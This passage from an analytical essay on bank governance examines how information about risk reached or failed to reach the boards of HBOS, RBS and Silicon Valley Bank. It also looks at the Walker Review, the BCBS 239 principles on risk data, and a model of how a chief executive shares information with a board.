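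HBOS's directors never had a reliable figure for the group's total property exposure. In May 2006 the group's credit risk committee, made up of executives, asked for the exposure across all divisions. Several businesses could not provide it, partly because of weak systems and partly because they had little time. The resulting paper described the difficulty of getting the data as the most significant finding, and as more worrying in the riskier kinds of lending. The credit risk committee wanted the paper to go to the bank's executive committee. When a fuller version came back in July, still with many gaps, the credit risk committee sent it to Hornby and the finance director, Phil Hodkinson, as material for the annual plan. The plan that followed mentioned "an increased focus on data accuracy" but contained no strategy for achieving it.

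This was mild filtering, since Hornby and Hodkinson were themselves directors and nobody seems to have meant to hide anything. But the non-executives received a plan for growth instead of a paper showing that the bank could not measure its largest risk. HBOS also had no way of considering how its divisions might suffer losses at the same time. A single property slump could hurt both Corporate, which financed commercial property, and Retail, which lent to landlords.

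Other bad news about Corporate came late because HBOS itself found out late. The Blue Book for April 2008 showed that 22% of the division's risk ratings were out of date and that 60% needed attention. By then Corporate had stopped almost all new lending. Early that year the bank had also revalued the buildings securing its property investment loans. The revaluation raised the share of the portfolio made up of loans larger than the value of the property from 4% to 14%.

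### Funding

Funding is the clearest example of a risk that HBOS's directors knew about. A bank that lends more than its customers deposit has to borrow the difference from other banks and investors in the wholesale markets, and keep replacing those loans as they fall due. The minutes of the March 2005 board meeting record that HBOS was "structurally illiquid". Board papers often discussed funding. In May 2007 the directors heard that HBOS depended on wholesale markets more than its competitors did, but that it had enough funding capacity for its plans.

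The HBOS board saw funding as a limit on growth. Hodkinson told the parliamentary commission that the frequent references to funding were about the bank's ability to support growth in five to ten years' time, not its short-term survival. HBOS lengthened the terms of its borrowing and sought more deposits, but its lending grew faster than its deposits, so it became more dependent on borrowing.

John Mack, a former treasurer of Bank of America who joined the board in May 2007, saw the same position differently. He recalled telling Stevenson and Hornby that HBOS's liquidity worried him as a business manager, whatever the regulations allowed. Of the eleven non-executives who served with Stevenson between 2005 and 2008, Mack was the only one who had worked in the operations of a bank. A former bank treasurer would readily understand the phrase "structurally illiquid", but a director from another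 industry may have taken it for one more technical problem that management was already handling.

### The risk staff and the divisions

HBOS's group risk staff were supposed to check the divisions but had little power over them. Jo Dawson, who became the first group risk director in January 2005, told the commission that her role was "not an authority, it was an influence" and that her department could not veto a decision. She had come from sales. Two more directors followed her by 2008, neither a credit specialist, and none of the three held the post for more than 18 months. The divisions had their own risk staff, whose pay depended partly on how well their division performed.

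Corporate's credit decisions received little independent assessment. In practice, the heads of Corporate and International approved each other's large loans. Group risk staff sampled approved loans to check whether the division had followed its procedure. Internal auditors did not assess credit decisions, because they thought the expertise lay with group risk or with the business. Each group could reasonably believe that someone else was judging the quality of the loans.

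Risk reports were also negotiated before directors saw them. HBOS had no board risk committee, but each division had a risk control committee chaired by a non-executive. Angela Smith, who was head of financial and operational risk until late 2005, told the regulators that her staff were pressed to agree a view with the divisions so that the non-executives would get an acceptable position. Meetings of the Corporate division's committee could have 20 people in the room. Its chairman, Ron Garrick, had been very successful in industry and said his earlier knowledge of banking was of companies borrowing and arranging overdrafts. He did not sit on the audit committee, the only committee of directors that looked at risk across the whole bank.

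Smith was describing an argument he had lost inside the bank, but Dawson's recollection of what reached the board fits his account. She said that until early 2008 almost every group risk and internal audit report on Corporate described a steadily improving business with more still to do. In July 2008 the third risk director, Peter Hickman, told the board that HBOS was well behind its peers in managing its loan portfolio and that its credit risk skills lagged the industry. Less than three months later, HBOS needed emergency loans from the Bank of England.

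### Paul Moore

The directors had heard a complaint about the risk function more than three years before Hickman's report. Paul Moore, the head of regulatory risk, was responsible for checking that HBOS followed the FSA's rules until he left in December 2004. In February 2009 he told the House of Commons Treasury Committee he had warned the board that HBOS was growing too fast and that its controls had not kept up with its sales culture. He said that Crosby had dismissed him for this and then given the top risk job to a sales manager.

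HBOS replied that KPMG had investigated Moore's allegations and found no merit in them. Crosby also rejected them, though he resigned as deputy chairman of the FSA that month. KPMG was judging controls at a bank whose accounts it also audited.

The later findings support Moore's objection to Dawson's appointment, which Smith shared. The earlier investigation had concluded that a risk director did not need strong technical skills if her staff had them. But the FCA and PRA pointed out that the three most senior and qualified people in risk, including Moore and Smith, had all left by the end of 2005. They thought none of the risk directors had the time or experience to become effective. Dawson disagreed and said she had a strong and capable team.

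Moore's larger claim was that he had foreseen the disaster and HBOS's directors silenced him. This is harder to accept in full, because his job was compliance with the regulator's rules, while the heaviest losses came from corporate and overseas lending. He described a "cultural indisposition to challenge" to the commission, and several other witnesses said much the same. His complaint did reach the board, but the investigation gave the directors a reason to take no further action.

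### What the regulator had told the board

Between 2005 and 2008 the FSA, the auditor and the bank's own reviewers all made the board aware that Corporate's controls needed strengthening. In a formal report in 2004, the accountants PwC had approved the design of HBOS's risk management, on condition that the central risk staff challenged the divisions rigorously and had "teeth". Papers from group risk in 2005, 2006 and 2007 all recorded that more work was needed. The directors also read that Corporate's risk framework was "fit for purpose", and they seem to have preferred that message.

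In 2007 the FSA turned down HBOS's application to calculate how much capital it needed using its own models of corporate loans. Stevenson wrote to the FSA's chairman in June to contest the decision. In January 2008 he told the FSA that HBOS had probably judged recent credit cycles better than any of the world's 20 largest banks, and in March he wrote that the bank was "in as safe a harbour as is possible". A chairman should normally put his bank's case to its regulator, but these letters suggest that by then Stevenson was defending the executives' view when he should have been testing it. The FSA's successors later admitted that it had not pressed its own warnings hard enough.

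### What HBOS's directors replied

Most directors told the regulators that Stevenson had welcomed debate. Brian Ivory remembered a culture of challenge, and Garrick called the board by far the best he had ever sat on. But Dawson thought there would have been more discussion if Stevenson had not announced his own opinion before inviting questions, and Higgins had seen little challenge on many aspects of the business.

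The best evidence of how much the HBOS board challenged executives comes from the non-executives themselves in 2007, before the bank's failure gave them reason to defend their reputations. They met to discuss the board's performance, wanted more debate, and recorded slight concerns that Lord Stevenson's style as chairman did not always encourage it. A year later they considered these concerns "much more muted". The minutes of ordinary meetings are less useful because they mostly summarise the papers. The November 2007 minutes reproduce passages from a paper on risk appetite and record no discussion of it, though there may have been some. The regulators acknowledged that their evidence of weak challenge was circumstantial, but thought there was a great deal of it.

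Crosby and Hornby both denied having pushed for growth. The commission's barrister asked Cummings whether head office had pressed him to do things he thought unsafe or whether this was normal budgeting, and he answered that it was a bit of both. According to The Independent's *Worse than Fred Goodwin!*, HBOS's managers blamed the losses on the unpredictable events of the credit crunch, and the commission dismissed this. It had good reason to, because it estimated that losses in the Corporate, International and Treasury divisions would have made HBOS insolvent whatever happened to its funding, as the commission's chairman, Andrew Tyrie, explained in the UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management"* (2013).

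The commission gave most weight to the directors' own failings. It held Stevenson, Crosby and Hornby primarily responsible, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. It called the board "a model of self-delusion, of the triumph of process over purpose", as quoted in *UK* (2013), a post on the legal blog Corporate Law and Governance. The FCA and PRA gave more weight than the commission did to bad information, but they too treated it as a problem the board had allowed to persist, and most of their examples concern facts the directors had and did not pursue.

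No proceeding against the whole board tested these judgements. Littleton Chambers' *HBOS report risky business* notes that the FSA banned Cummings and fined him £500,000 in 2012, and that he was the only executive on the board to face such a penalty. Andrew Green, a barrister who reviewed how the FSA handled the case, concluded that the regulator should have investigated more widely, according to Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2015).

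### RBS and the two files on ABN AMRO

RBS's directors made their most damaging decision, to bid for the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, knowing how little information they had. In March 2007 Barclays announced that it was in merger talks with ABN AMRO. RBS, Santander of Spain and the Belgian-Dutch group Fortis made a rival bid, planning to divide the bank among themselves. The €71.1 billion takeover was the largest in banking history. RBS's share of the price equalled about 61% of its tier 1 capital, the money that regulators expect to absorb losses first.

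RBS's board considered the bid at seven meetings between March and September, and a smaller group, the Chairman's Committee, considered it at twelve. The March minutes record that the purchase was not a "must do" deal and that it would be harder to carry out than RBS's earlier takeovers.

A listed company usually shows competing bidders very little during due diligence, the examination a buyer makes before paying. ABN AMRO gave RBS the same material it had given Barclays, which consisted of two lever arch files, a CD and an online store of documents about LaSalle, ABN AMRO's American bank. RBS had this material on April 29 and presented its findings to the Chairman's Committee on May 3. Its staff got little further access after May 4.

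Most of RBS's due diligence on ABN AMRO went into estimating cost savings. RBS's risk specialists had also wanted to examine how ABN AMRO estimated its loan losses and how much its trading profits might vary, but they could not see enough to judge either. Both areas later cost RBS a lot of money. Executives nevertheless told the committee that most of the teams had found "no show stoppers". This was accurate, but the teams could not have found problems in loans they were unable to inspect. The directors also took comfort from ABN AMRO's registration with the SEC in the United States. Their investment banking advisers would receive five-sixths of their fee only if the purchase went through.

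RBS had at first wanted ABN AMRO mainly for LaSalle. ABN AMRO agreed in April to sell LaSalle to Bank of America, and on July 13 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the sale could go ahead. The ruling gave RBS's directors a chance to reconsider. The Chairman's Committee met two days later, and the three banks went ahead at the same price of €38.40 a share, with RBS to receive the proceeds of the LaSalle sale. Once they published the offer on July 20, they could withdraw only in narrow circumstances. As markets worsened in August and September, the board took legal advice on whether it could use one of these circumstances to get a lower price. The purchase closed on October 17.

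The directors knew that the deal would stretch the bank's capital. RBS forecast that its core capital ratio, a stricter measure, would drop from 5.07% to 4.65%, and regarded this as acceptable. It actually fell to about 4%. Executives had not fully considered how the deal would affect funding. A lender willing to advance £500 million to each bank separately might advance less than £1 billion to the two combined, so the purchase reduced what RBS could borrow just as it needed to borrow more.

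The FSA concluded that the board's decision-making was defective and that bidding on such limited evidence could reasonably be called a gamble, but it accepted that the directors might still have gone ahead with full access. The former chairman, chief executive, finance director and non-executives all confirmed that the board had been unanimous. Shareholders cast 94.5% of their votes for the purchase. In February 2009 the chairman at the time of the bid told Parliament that the bid had been "a bad mistake". The FSA's lawyers decided against a case over the due diligence because there was no standard to measure it against and RBS had done about as much as other bidders in contested takeovers.

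### RBS's own CDO positions

The troubled trading assets that RBS later moved into a separate unit lost £3.2 billion in 2007 and £7.8 billion in 2008. Roughly two-thirds of these losses came from positions that RBS had built up itself, so even a perfect examination of ABN AMRO would have missed them. RBS had decided in mid-2006 to expand aggressively in structured credit, the business of making and trading securities such as CDOs. By early 2007 it held enough of these securities to be certain of some loss when the market fell.

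RBS, like UBS, trusted the super-senior layers, though at UBS, routinely reporting them net of hedges had also hidden their size. The FSA wrote that it had been no more aware than RBS that these positions endangered the balance sheet as well as the year's budgeted profit. This implies that people at RBS who knew about the positions still misjudged the danger. A director told that subprime might cost the investment bank part of its profit target would have had no reason to worry about the bank's survival.

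RBS's directors must have known the scale of the losses by February 28, 2008, when the bank published its 2007 results. By early 2008 its managers were already arguing with the auditor over how to value the super-senior CDOs. RBS had discussed its subprime exposure with the FSA in April 2007, so some of its staff were aware of the subject before the board committed itself to ABN AMRO. It matters a great deal whether the directors learned the size of the positions before or after July 20. Before then, they could have dropped the bid and kept the capital to cover RBS's own losses. Afterward, they could mainly decide how quickly to sell or hedge, which RBS did more slowly than many of its competitors.

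The FSA was less willing to rank the failings at RBS than the two inquiries into HBOS had been. On the ABN AMRO takeover, it blamed the directors' judgement, because they knew what information they had not seen. On the other failings, it only raised questions. It first asked whether the board had really challenged the executives and whether the chief executive, Fred Goodwin, had discouraged this. It then asked whether directors had received adequate information about the risks of new strategies, and whether the reports could have warned them that risks were building up across the bank. Before the crisis, FSA supervisors had noted that Goodwin was dominant and that the board did not challenge him enough. But board minutes seldom record how directors argued, so the FSA could not be certain how far they had challenged the executives.

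The FSA also suggested that RBS's board may have been weaker in practice than it looked from its composition and formal processes. Lack of banking experience therefore explains less at RBS than at HBOS, where it explains a good deal. Walker had already argued in 2009 that behaviour in the boardroom mattered more than how a board was organised.

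## The Walker Review and the reforms that followed

David Walker formed that view years before anyone published evidence from the boardrooms of RBS or HBOS, and he relied on submissions and conversations rather than seized board papers or emails. The prime minister appointed him in February 2009. He published a consultation paper on July 16, took comments until October 1 and issued his final report, *A review of corporate governance in UK banks and other financial industry entities*, on November 26. It quotes many of the comments, including much of the case against his proposals, though Walker chose which critics to quote.

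### Behaviour before organisation

Walker began by noting that banks in the same country, with the same markets and regulators, had fared very differently in the crisis. He argued that only differences in how people ran them could fully explain this, and he traced the main failings of their boards to "patterns of behaviour".

Walker thought a board should handle a major decision in four steps. The executives present a proposal, the directors challenge it, the board decides, and the executives then have full power to carry out the decision. In the July paper, he wrote that "some" boards had skipped the challenge, and by November he had changed this to "many".

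Walker gave several reasons why directors might not challenge a bank's executives. A director who questions a plan his colleagues support can look disloyal, and if he keeps quiet, they may take his silence for agreement. A successful chief executive may not tolerate questions. Several of the troubled banks had experienced financiers on their boards, and the other directors may have relied on them too much. Walker made the chairman responsible for changing this, and thought the chairman of a major bank should spend about two-thirds of his time on the job.

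Walker's comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a bank with few American mortgages in 2007 may have had a sceptical board or may never have been in that business. He took advice on whether academic research showed that non-executive directors improve a company's decisions, and learned that it offered little guidance. He still believed that banks with long-entrenched executives and little outside input had done worse than others, which fits RBS, but he gave no names or figures to support this.

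Walker put behaviour first, but he also wrote that the critical failures at many banks had less to do with audit and compliance than with "defective information flow", poor analytical tools and poor judgement about what the information meant. He warned that financial experience would not help non-executives if management information did not reach them. This is a problem for his four steps, because directors can challenge only what the executives present. A combative director at Lehman's September 2007 meeting could have attacked the growth strategy, but he could not have learned from the August average that the firm was over its limit that day.

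Walker made the chairman responsible for ensuring that directors receive all relevant information in "accurate, timely and clear form". This wording addresses almost exactly the problems of filtered, delayed and obscured information. But a chairman gets most of his information from the same executives as the other directors do. Lehman's chairman was also its chief executive, and HBOS's chairman wrote to the regulator to defend his executives' view of the bank.

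### What the recommendations would have changed

Non-executive directors of big British banks and insurers typically spent about 25 days a year on the job. Walker wanted several non-executives on each major bank's board to spend at least 30 to 36 days. He also wanted banks to provide "dedicated support" for directors who needed advice beyond the normal board papers. Some respondents feared this would create a rival to the company secretariat, which organises board meetings, but Walker explained that the secretariat could provide the support itself. He thought outside advisers would be no more dependable and might cause needless friction with the executives. The support would therefore be separate from the usual board process but not independent of management.

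At Lehman, a helper of this kind could have asked for the latest daily risk figure before each meeting, and the directors would have seen how far out of date the averages were. The same request would have achieved little at UBS, because the executives there also saw only net figures.

Walker also recommended that every large listed bank have a board risk committee separate from its audit committee. He thought audit committees already had too much to do and mostly reviewed past accounts and whether staff had followed procedure. The risk committee would consider how much risk the bank should take in future and what could make it fail. It would have a non-executive chair and a non-executive majority, and could meet without the chief executive.

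HBOS had no such committee. A committee might have insisted on a figure for the group's total property exposure, though the bank would have struggled to produce it with the systems it had. Lehman had a finance and risk committee, but it apparently overlooked the slide on what the stress tests left out. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales warned Walker that committees could encourage boards to delegate too much of their discussion of risk. He agreed that the whole board remained responsible.

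Walker wanted the committee's papers to be short, with the main issues clearly marked, and he dismissed "a sequence of impenetrable slides". He thought a chief risk officer (CRO) who could not reduce a subject to its essentials was probably the wrong person for the job. Such papers would have helped the readers of HBOS's Blue Books. But a shorter paper leaves more out, which makes it easier to filter out information and leaves directors more dependent on whoever writes the summary.

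Walker's proposals aimed to protect the independence of the chief risk officer (CRO), who would have no ties to any business unit and could veto a transaction or product that exceeded the board's tolerance for risk. The CRO would report to the risk committee as well as to the chief executive or finance director, and could go straight to the committee's chairman if he disagreed with either executive. The bank could not remove him without the board's prior agreement, and the chairman of the board or of its pay committee would approve his pay. RBS, by then mostly owned by the state, wrote in support of these protections.

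At Lehman, such a CRO could have told the committee that she had wanted a much lower limit than management chose. At HBOS, the risk director would have had the power to stop a deal as well as the influence Jo Dawson described. The protections would have helped much less at UBS, where the risk staff had accepted that the super-senior positions were hedged. They also depend on the board's willingness to use them, since directors who admire their chief executive can agree to remove the CRO.

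Walker asked only that the risk committee be "attentive to the potential added value" of outside advice. Some respondents doubted that good advisers existed, or feared that they would undermine the CRO. Walker replied that the committee should decide for itself, and quoted a chairman who thought an adviser was valuable partly for giving the committee insomnia. He wanted advisers to examine whether a bank's stress tests covered a wide enough range of unlikely disasters. UBS needed this because its stress tests were mild, but the consultants it did hire had recommended investing in CDOs.

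Walker's recommendation on takeovers reads like a response to RBS's purchase of ABN AMRO, although he did not present it that way. The risk committee would oversee an examination of the target and report to the board before the board decided whether to proceed. Walker wanted the board to decide whether a deal was worth doing before the investment bankers began work on carrying it out, because their fees often depended on completion. This could have given RBS's directors an assessment of the bid from people with no stake in it, but RBS would still have lacked access to ABN AMRO's loan files. The directors would have learned nothing new from a warning that RBS had seen too little.

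Finally, Walker wanted each bank to publish an annual risk report describing its main exposures and risk appetite and outlining its stress tests. Lehman had dropped the description of risk appetite from its public filings, and a shareholder comparing two years' reports might have asked why. The fund manager Barclays Global Investors supported the idea but feared that banks would repeat standard paragraphs every year. Walker left it to boards to prevent this and decided against giving shareholders an advisory vote on the report. A risk report would not have helped at UBS, because the bank could have published its net exposures in good faith.

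### "Comply or explain"

Walker wanted many of these proposals to go into the Combined Code or into guidance, and most were not meant to become law. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) maintained the Code, a set of standards for companies listed in London. A company had to follow each provision or tell its shareholders why it had not.

Some critics of this approach wanted more of the provisions in the FSA's rulebook, which would make them mandatory for banks. Others complained that shareholders already treated the Code as "comply or else" and ignored reasonable explanations. Walker agreed that investors should be more flexible, and argued against extending the rules. He thought a legal requirement worked well for something specific, such as how much capital a bank must hold, but that directors could obey any rule about procedure without asking serious questions. Laws also tend to catch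 bad decisions more easily than failures to act. He believed directors would follow a code more willingly if they had helped to shape it.

These are good reasons not to require directors by law to challenge executives, but they are less convincing as reasons not to regulate what executives must tell the board. A law could specifically require executives to report every breach of a firm-wide limit to the risk committee within a week, and an inspector could check compliance against the bank's records. Under such a rule, Lehman's directors would have known about the breach by the middle of 2007, whether or not they were willing to challenge executives.

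Walker made one exception to "comply or explain". He asked for a new law requiring the largest banks to publish, in bands, how many employees earned over £1 million, and wrote that this "cannot realistically be left as an optional matter". His final report proposed no comparable legal requirement on what executives must tell their boards.

The Code's effectiveness also depended on how well it was checked. In research for the review, the accountants Grant Thornton found that companies which departed from the Code generally explained why, but that the explanations varied in quality. The FSA checked that an explanation existed but did not assess its quality. It told Walker that it would pay more attention to the content of explanations from larger financial firms.

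Some respondents suggested adopting the two-tier boards common in Germany, where a supervisory board meets separately from the executives. Walker answered that supervisory board members did not seem to get better or faster information, and that they lost the chance to argue with the executives in the same room. He found nothing in the recent experience of Germany, Switzerland or the Benelux countries to recommend the change.

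Paul Moore, the former head of regulatory risk at HBOS, and his co-author, Peter Hamilton, proposed a bigger change. They wanted the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit to report to a new non-executive director responsible for "Oversight, Assurance and Ethics" instead of to executives. The group would meet the FSA at least four times a year. Moore and Hamilton argued that managers who told powerful people the truth took a real personal risk.

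Walker replied that such ideas seemed to come from "very specific circumstances". He said a CRO whose warnings the executives ignored should go to the chairman of the risk committee or of the board, and should approach the FSA on his own initiative only if they ignored him too. This is a weak answer, because the circumstances were the failure of a large bank, and Walker was relying on the people Moore thought had let him down. But Moore's complaint reached HBOS's board, which accepted an investigation that rejected it. A new director would have helped only if he had been more willing than the others to believe Moore. Regular meetings with the FSA might have helped more, if the FSA had been willing to act on what it heard.

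In 2010 the FRC replaced the Combined Code with separate codes for companies and their investors, as Walker had proposed. The UK Corporate Governance Code and the Stewardship Code both kept the "comply or explain" approach.

### The Basel principles on risk data

Walker's proposals depended on banks being able to measure their own risks when asked. But HBOS could not add up its property loans, and UBS had no single figure for its subprime positions. In January 2013 the Basel Committee issued BCBS 239, a set of principles to deal with this problem.

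Eleven of the principles apply to banks. They make the board and senior management responsible for the quality of risk data, and require computer systems that can combine figures from every part of the bank. The data must be accurate, complete and up to date, and flexible enough for the bank to answer new questions. The rest of the eleven concern reports, which must be accurate, comprehensive, clear and frequent, and must reach the people who need them. A bank that met the principles could have produced the property total that HBOS lacked. The principles would have helped less with Lehman's missing limit, because the firm had the correct figures every day and chose what to put on the chart.

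The largest international banks had until 2016 to comply. *Banks Burdened by Basel* (Flanagan, 2015) reported that a year before the deadline, 14 of 31 banks said they would miss it. A-Team Insight's *BCBS Says Bank Compliance with Risk Aggregation Principles is Unsatisfactory* reported that supervisors found only one fully compliant bank after the deadline. At the end of 2018, the Basel Committee found no bank that fully complied.

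The Basel Committee reported in November 2023, seven years after the deadline, that two of the 31 banks it assessed complied with all the principles as of 2022. No principle was fully implemented at every bank.

These figures probably make the banks look worse than they are, because a bank that falls slightly short on one principle fails the whole test. The average ratings are more informative, and they were not improving much either. According to *Risk Data Aggregation & Risk Reporting* (2024), a summary of the 2023 findings by the consultancy Forvis Mazars, average ratings fell between 2019 and 2022 for governance, timeliness, and the accuracy and clarity of reports. Completeness stayed about the same. The share of banks that fully met the governance principle rose over the same period even though its average rating fell, so the gap between the best banks and the rest seems to have widened.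 Supervisors may also have become stricter in their ratings. Even so, it is discouraging that reports were rated less timely and less clear more than a decade after the crisis.

In May 2024 the European Central Bank published a guide to what it expects of the banks it supervises. That July, American regulators fined Citigroup about $136 million for making too little progress on data and control problems that they had ordered it in 2020 to fix. A fine gives executives a reason to pay for better systems, but it does not ensure that the figures will reach the board in a form that directors understand.

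### Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) on March 10, 2023, is a useful test of the ideas of Walker and the Basel Committee. SVB had a board risk committee and limits on its interest-rate risk, but its managers responded to a breach of those limits by changing how they measured the risk. The failure does not show whether banks followed Walker's or the Committee's recommendations, because SVB was American and was not one of the global banks that had to meet the 2016 deadline.

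Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology and life science companies. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as its customers raised money from investors and deposited it, mostly in accounts too large for government insurance to cover in full. SVB put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value, and customers started to withdraw their deposits.

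*Hear no EVE, see no EVE*, an article on SVB's failure, describes the two main ways a bank can measure how a change in interest rates would affect it. Net interest income is the interest a bank earns minus the interest it pays, usually over the next year or two. Economic value of equity (EVE) is the value today of everything the bank will receive minus everything it will pay, including payments many years away. A change in rates can raise one and lower the other. In the first half of 2022, SVB expected rising rates to increase its net interest income, the measure a manager with a bonus tied to the current year's profits would look at, but measures of long-term value showed much more danger.

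SVB had exceeded its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure. An internal report for the last quarter of 2021, cited in the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, noted that SVB was over its limit for economic value of equity (EVE). Managers could have sold long-term bonds or bought protection against rising rates. Instead, in April 2022 they changed an assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits in the bank.

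The assumption matters because a bank gains from cheap deposits when rates rise. If a customer leaves money in an account that pays almost nothing, the bank avoids borrowing elsewhere at the higher rate. The longer the customer stays, the larger this gain and the more of the loss on the bonds it appears to offset.

A hypothetical bank has $100 billion of bonds, $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of equity. The bank's limit is a 20% fall in economic value of equity (EVE) if interest rates rise by one percentage point. The bonds have a duration of five years, so that rise would reduce their value by about 5%. It would also reduce the value of the deposits according to their duration, but this is a gain for the bank because deposits are money it owes.

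| Assumed duration of deposits | Loss on bonds | Gain on deposits | Fall in EVE | Against the 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | $3.2 billion (32%) | Over |
| Four years | $5 billion | $3.6 billion | $1.4 billion (14%) | Within |
| Zero: customers leave at once | $5 billion | Nothing | $5 billion (50%) | Over |

Changing the assumption from two years to four ends the breach without the bank having to sell any bonds. These figures are hypothetical, but SVB's change worked the same way. The Federal Reserve called SVB's assumptions "counterintuitive", presumably because higher rates usually give customers a reason to move their money sooner. SVB also removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates.

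The bottom row is closest to what happened. On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and management expected them to take over $100 billion more on March 10. Together these sums were about 85% of the bank's deposits.

### What SVB's directors knew

The Federal Reserve concluded that SVB's full board "did not receive adequate information from management about risks" and did not hold management to account. In the Fed's clearest example, SVB repeatedly failed its own test of whether it had enough cash to survive a wave of withdrawals. The failures began in July 2022, but management did not properly highlight them to the board until November. Management also switched to milder assumptions for the test, which hid part of the shortfall.

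There is less evidence about what directors heard on interest rates. The board itself had set SVB's measures of risk appetite, and the Federal Reserve thought they gave "limited visibility" into the bank's weaknesses. Any directors who were shown the long-term measure against its limit would have seen breaches before April 2022 and an apparent improvement afterwards, just as rising rates were making the real position worse. That would have obscured the risk in a way that is harder to detect than Lehman's raising of its limits, because a director can more easily see that a limit has gone up than find an assumption about deposits inside a model.

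Walker had anticipated this problem when he wrote, though not in a numbered recommendation, that the risk committee should regularly review and approve the methods and assumptions behind a bank's risk measures. A committee that followed his advice would have had to approve the April 2022 change, and someone would have had to explain why customers would stay longer as rates rose. SVB's CRO was the obvious person to object but, according to Sodali's *SVB and Lehman Brothers*, stepped down that month.

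SVB also dropped the EVE measure from its last annual report, dated February 24, 2023, after disclosing it for a decade, according to Bloomberg Law. Neither the bank nor its auditor, KPMG, explained why. The disclosure was voluntary, and the risk report that Walker recommended would also have let the board choose what to include. The unexplained omission might have alerted a careful investor, but SVB failed two weeks after the report.

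There is also good evidence that the directors had enough warning to act. In April 2020 supervisors described SVB's risk staff as lacking authority, tools and resources, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. In May 2022 they told the bank that its risk-management programme was "not effective". When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. One director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth. The Federal Reserve thought the board often treated these findings as paperwork to clear and put short-term profits ahead of managing risk. Michael Barr, who led the Federal Reserve's review, blamed the directors in his covering letter for failing to oversee senior management.

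The Federal Reserve was reviewing its own supervision, and it finished within seven weeks of the failure, but it was frank about its mistakes. Those mistakes make the directors' inaction easier to understand. Its supervisors had rated SVB's management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021, despite repeatedly noting weak risk management. They knew about the breaches of the interest-rate limits and still rated the bank satisfactory on interest-rate risk. They did not tell SVB that its interest-rate models were unreliable until November 2022, seven months after the bank had changed its assumption about deposits.

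## What the cases share and where they differ

Each of the eleven facts below affected whether a bank survived or how much it lost. "None" in the last column means the directors had the fact in time and in plain words.

| Bank | Fact at issue | Who knew | When the board heard | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman | Risk above the firm-wide limit from mid-2007 | Risk staff and senior executives | October 15, 2007, after more than four months | Filtered, delayed and obscured |
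| Lehman | Limit on single deals no longer enforced | Senior executives | Not told | Filtered |
| Lehman | Property and private equity missing from stress tests | Risk staff | January 29, 2008, in one line of a slide | Delayed and obscured |
| Lehman | Up to $50 billion of Repo 105 | Executives and the auditor | Outside directors said they never knew | Filtered |
| Lehman | Much of the liquidity pool pledged to clearing banks | Executives | Not told in the months before bankruptcy | Filtered |
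| UBS | About $50 billion of super-senior CDO positions | The CDO desk and its managers, who thought them safe | August 6, 2007 (the chairman's office) | Obscured |
| HBOS | No reliable total for property lending | The credit risk committee, the chief executive and the finance director | Non-executives saw only a remark about data accuracy | Filtered, though mildly |
| HBOS | Heavy dependence on wholesale funding | Executives and directors | By March 2005 | None |
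| RBS | Hardly any access to ABN AMRO's loans | Executives and directors | Before the bid in July 2007 | None |
| RBS | Its own CDO positions | Managers in the investment bank | By February 28, 2008, possibly earlier | Unclear |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Failed its own test of available cash from July 2022 | Management | November 2022 | Delayed and obscured |

In eight of the eleven rows, the directors did not get the fact, got it late, or got it in a form that hid its meaning. Five of the rows are about Lehman, largely because Valukas published far more about Lehman than the Swiss regulator did about UBS, so this count is not a fair measure of how often boards go uninformed.

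### Three explanations

There are three common explanations for what happened in these boardrooms: executives kept facts from the directors, the directors knew enough and agreed with the strategy, or nobody in the bank had put the facts together. Evidence can partly distinguish between them. If executives withheld something, the bank's files should contain an accurate figure that is missing from the board pack. If the directors agreed, the minutes should show that they had the fact and went ahead. If nobody had put the facts together, the chief executive should have been as surprised by the truth as the board was.

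Lehman is the clearest case of executives withholding information from the board, and Repo 105 is the strongest example. Executives could follow it daily, but the outside directors had never heard of it. The remedy is a channel to the board that bypasses the chief executive, or a rule requiring him to report certain facts, such as every breach of a firm-wide limit. Neither remedy is foolproof. Lehman's audit committee had such a channel through Ernst & Young, but the auditors never passed on what Matthew Lee had told them.

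The explanation that directors were told of the risk and agreed to it fits RBS's bid for ABN AMRO and HBOS's dependence on borrowed money. RBS's directors knew how little their staff had seen of ABN AMRO and voted for the bid unanimously. HBOS's board minutes contained the words "structurally illiquid" more than three years before the bank ran out of money. Better reports would have done little for either board. The remedy has to be different directors, or an outside restraint on what any board may approve, such as a higher capital requirement or a regulator willing to block a takeover. HBOS is a partial exception because John Mack was the only non-executive with the experience to be alarmed by its funding, and the others needed training or more colleagues like him.

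UBS is the clearest case of a bank that had not assembled the facts, since its executives relied on the same net figures as everyone else. To measure its exposure better, it needed a limit on the face value of positions, a report of gross exposure, and one total for all its subprime securities. Who passed the figures to the board would have mattered only after those changes.

Several cases have more than one explanation. HBOS could not add up its property loans, and the paper explaining this failure did not reach the non-executives. Lehman's executives withheld a good deal from the board, but they also lacked information themselves. Richard Fuld was surprised by the stress test that Roger Nagioff showed him in May 2007. Lehman's directors also told Valukas that they would not necessarily have acted on fuller reports, so the board's agreement with the executives is part of the explanation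 even at the bank where withholding is best documented.

### Why a chief executive might tell a strict board less

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira's 2007 paper *A Theory of Friendly Boards* gives a reason to be cautious about appointing tougher, more independent directors in response to withholding. In its mathematical model, a board both advises and monitors the chief executive. He wants the advice but dislikes the monitoring, and giving the board more information improves both.

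In the model, shareholders first elect a board, which may be more or less independent of management. The chief executive then learns something about the firm's options and decides whether to tell the directors. The directors gather some information of their own and choose how closely to monitor him. That choice affects the probability that they take over the decision and impose the project they prefer. If they don't take over, he chooses the project, with whatever advice they can give.

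Adams and Ferreira assume that the chief executive values being in control, both for its own sake and because subordinates and future employers may think less of him if the board overrules him. They also assume that independent directors have less to lose by monitoring him, since their careers don't depend on his goodwill.

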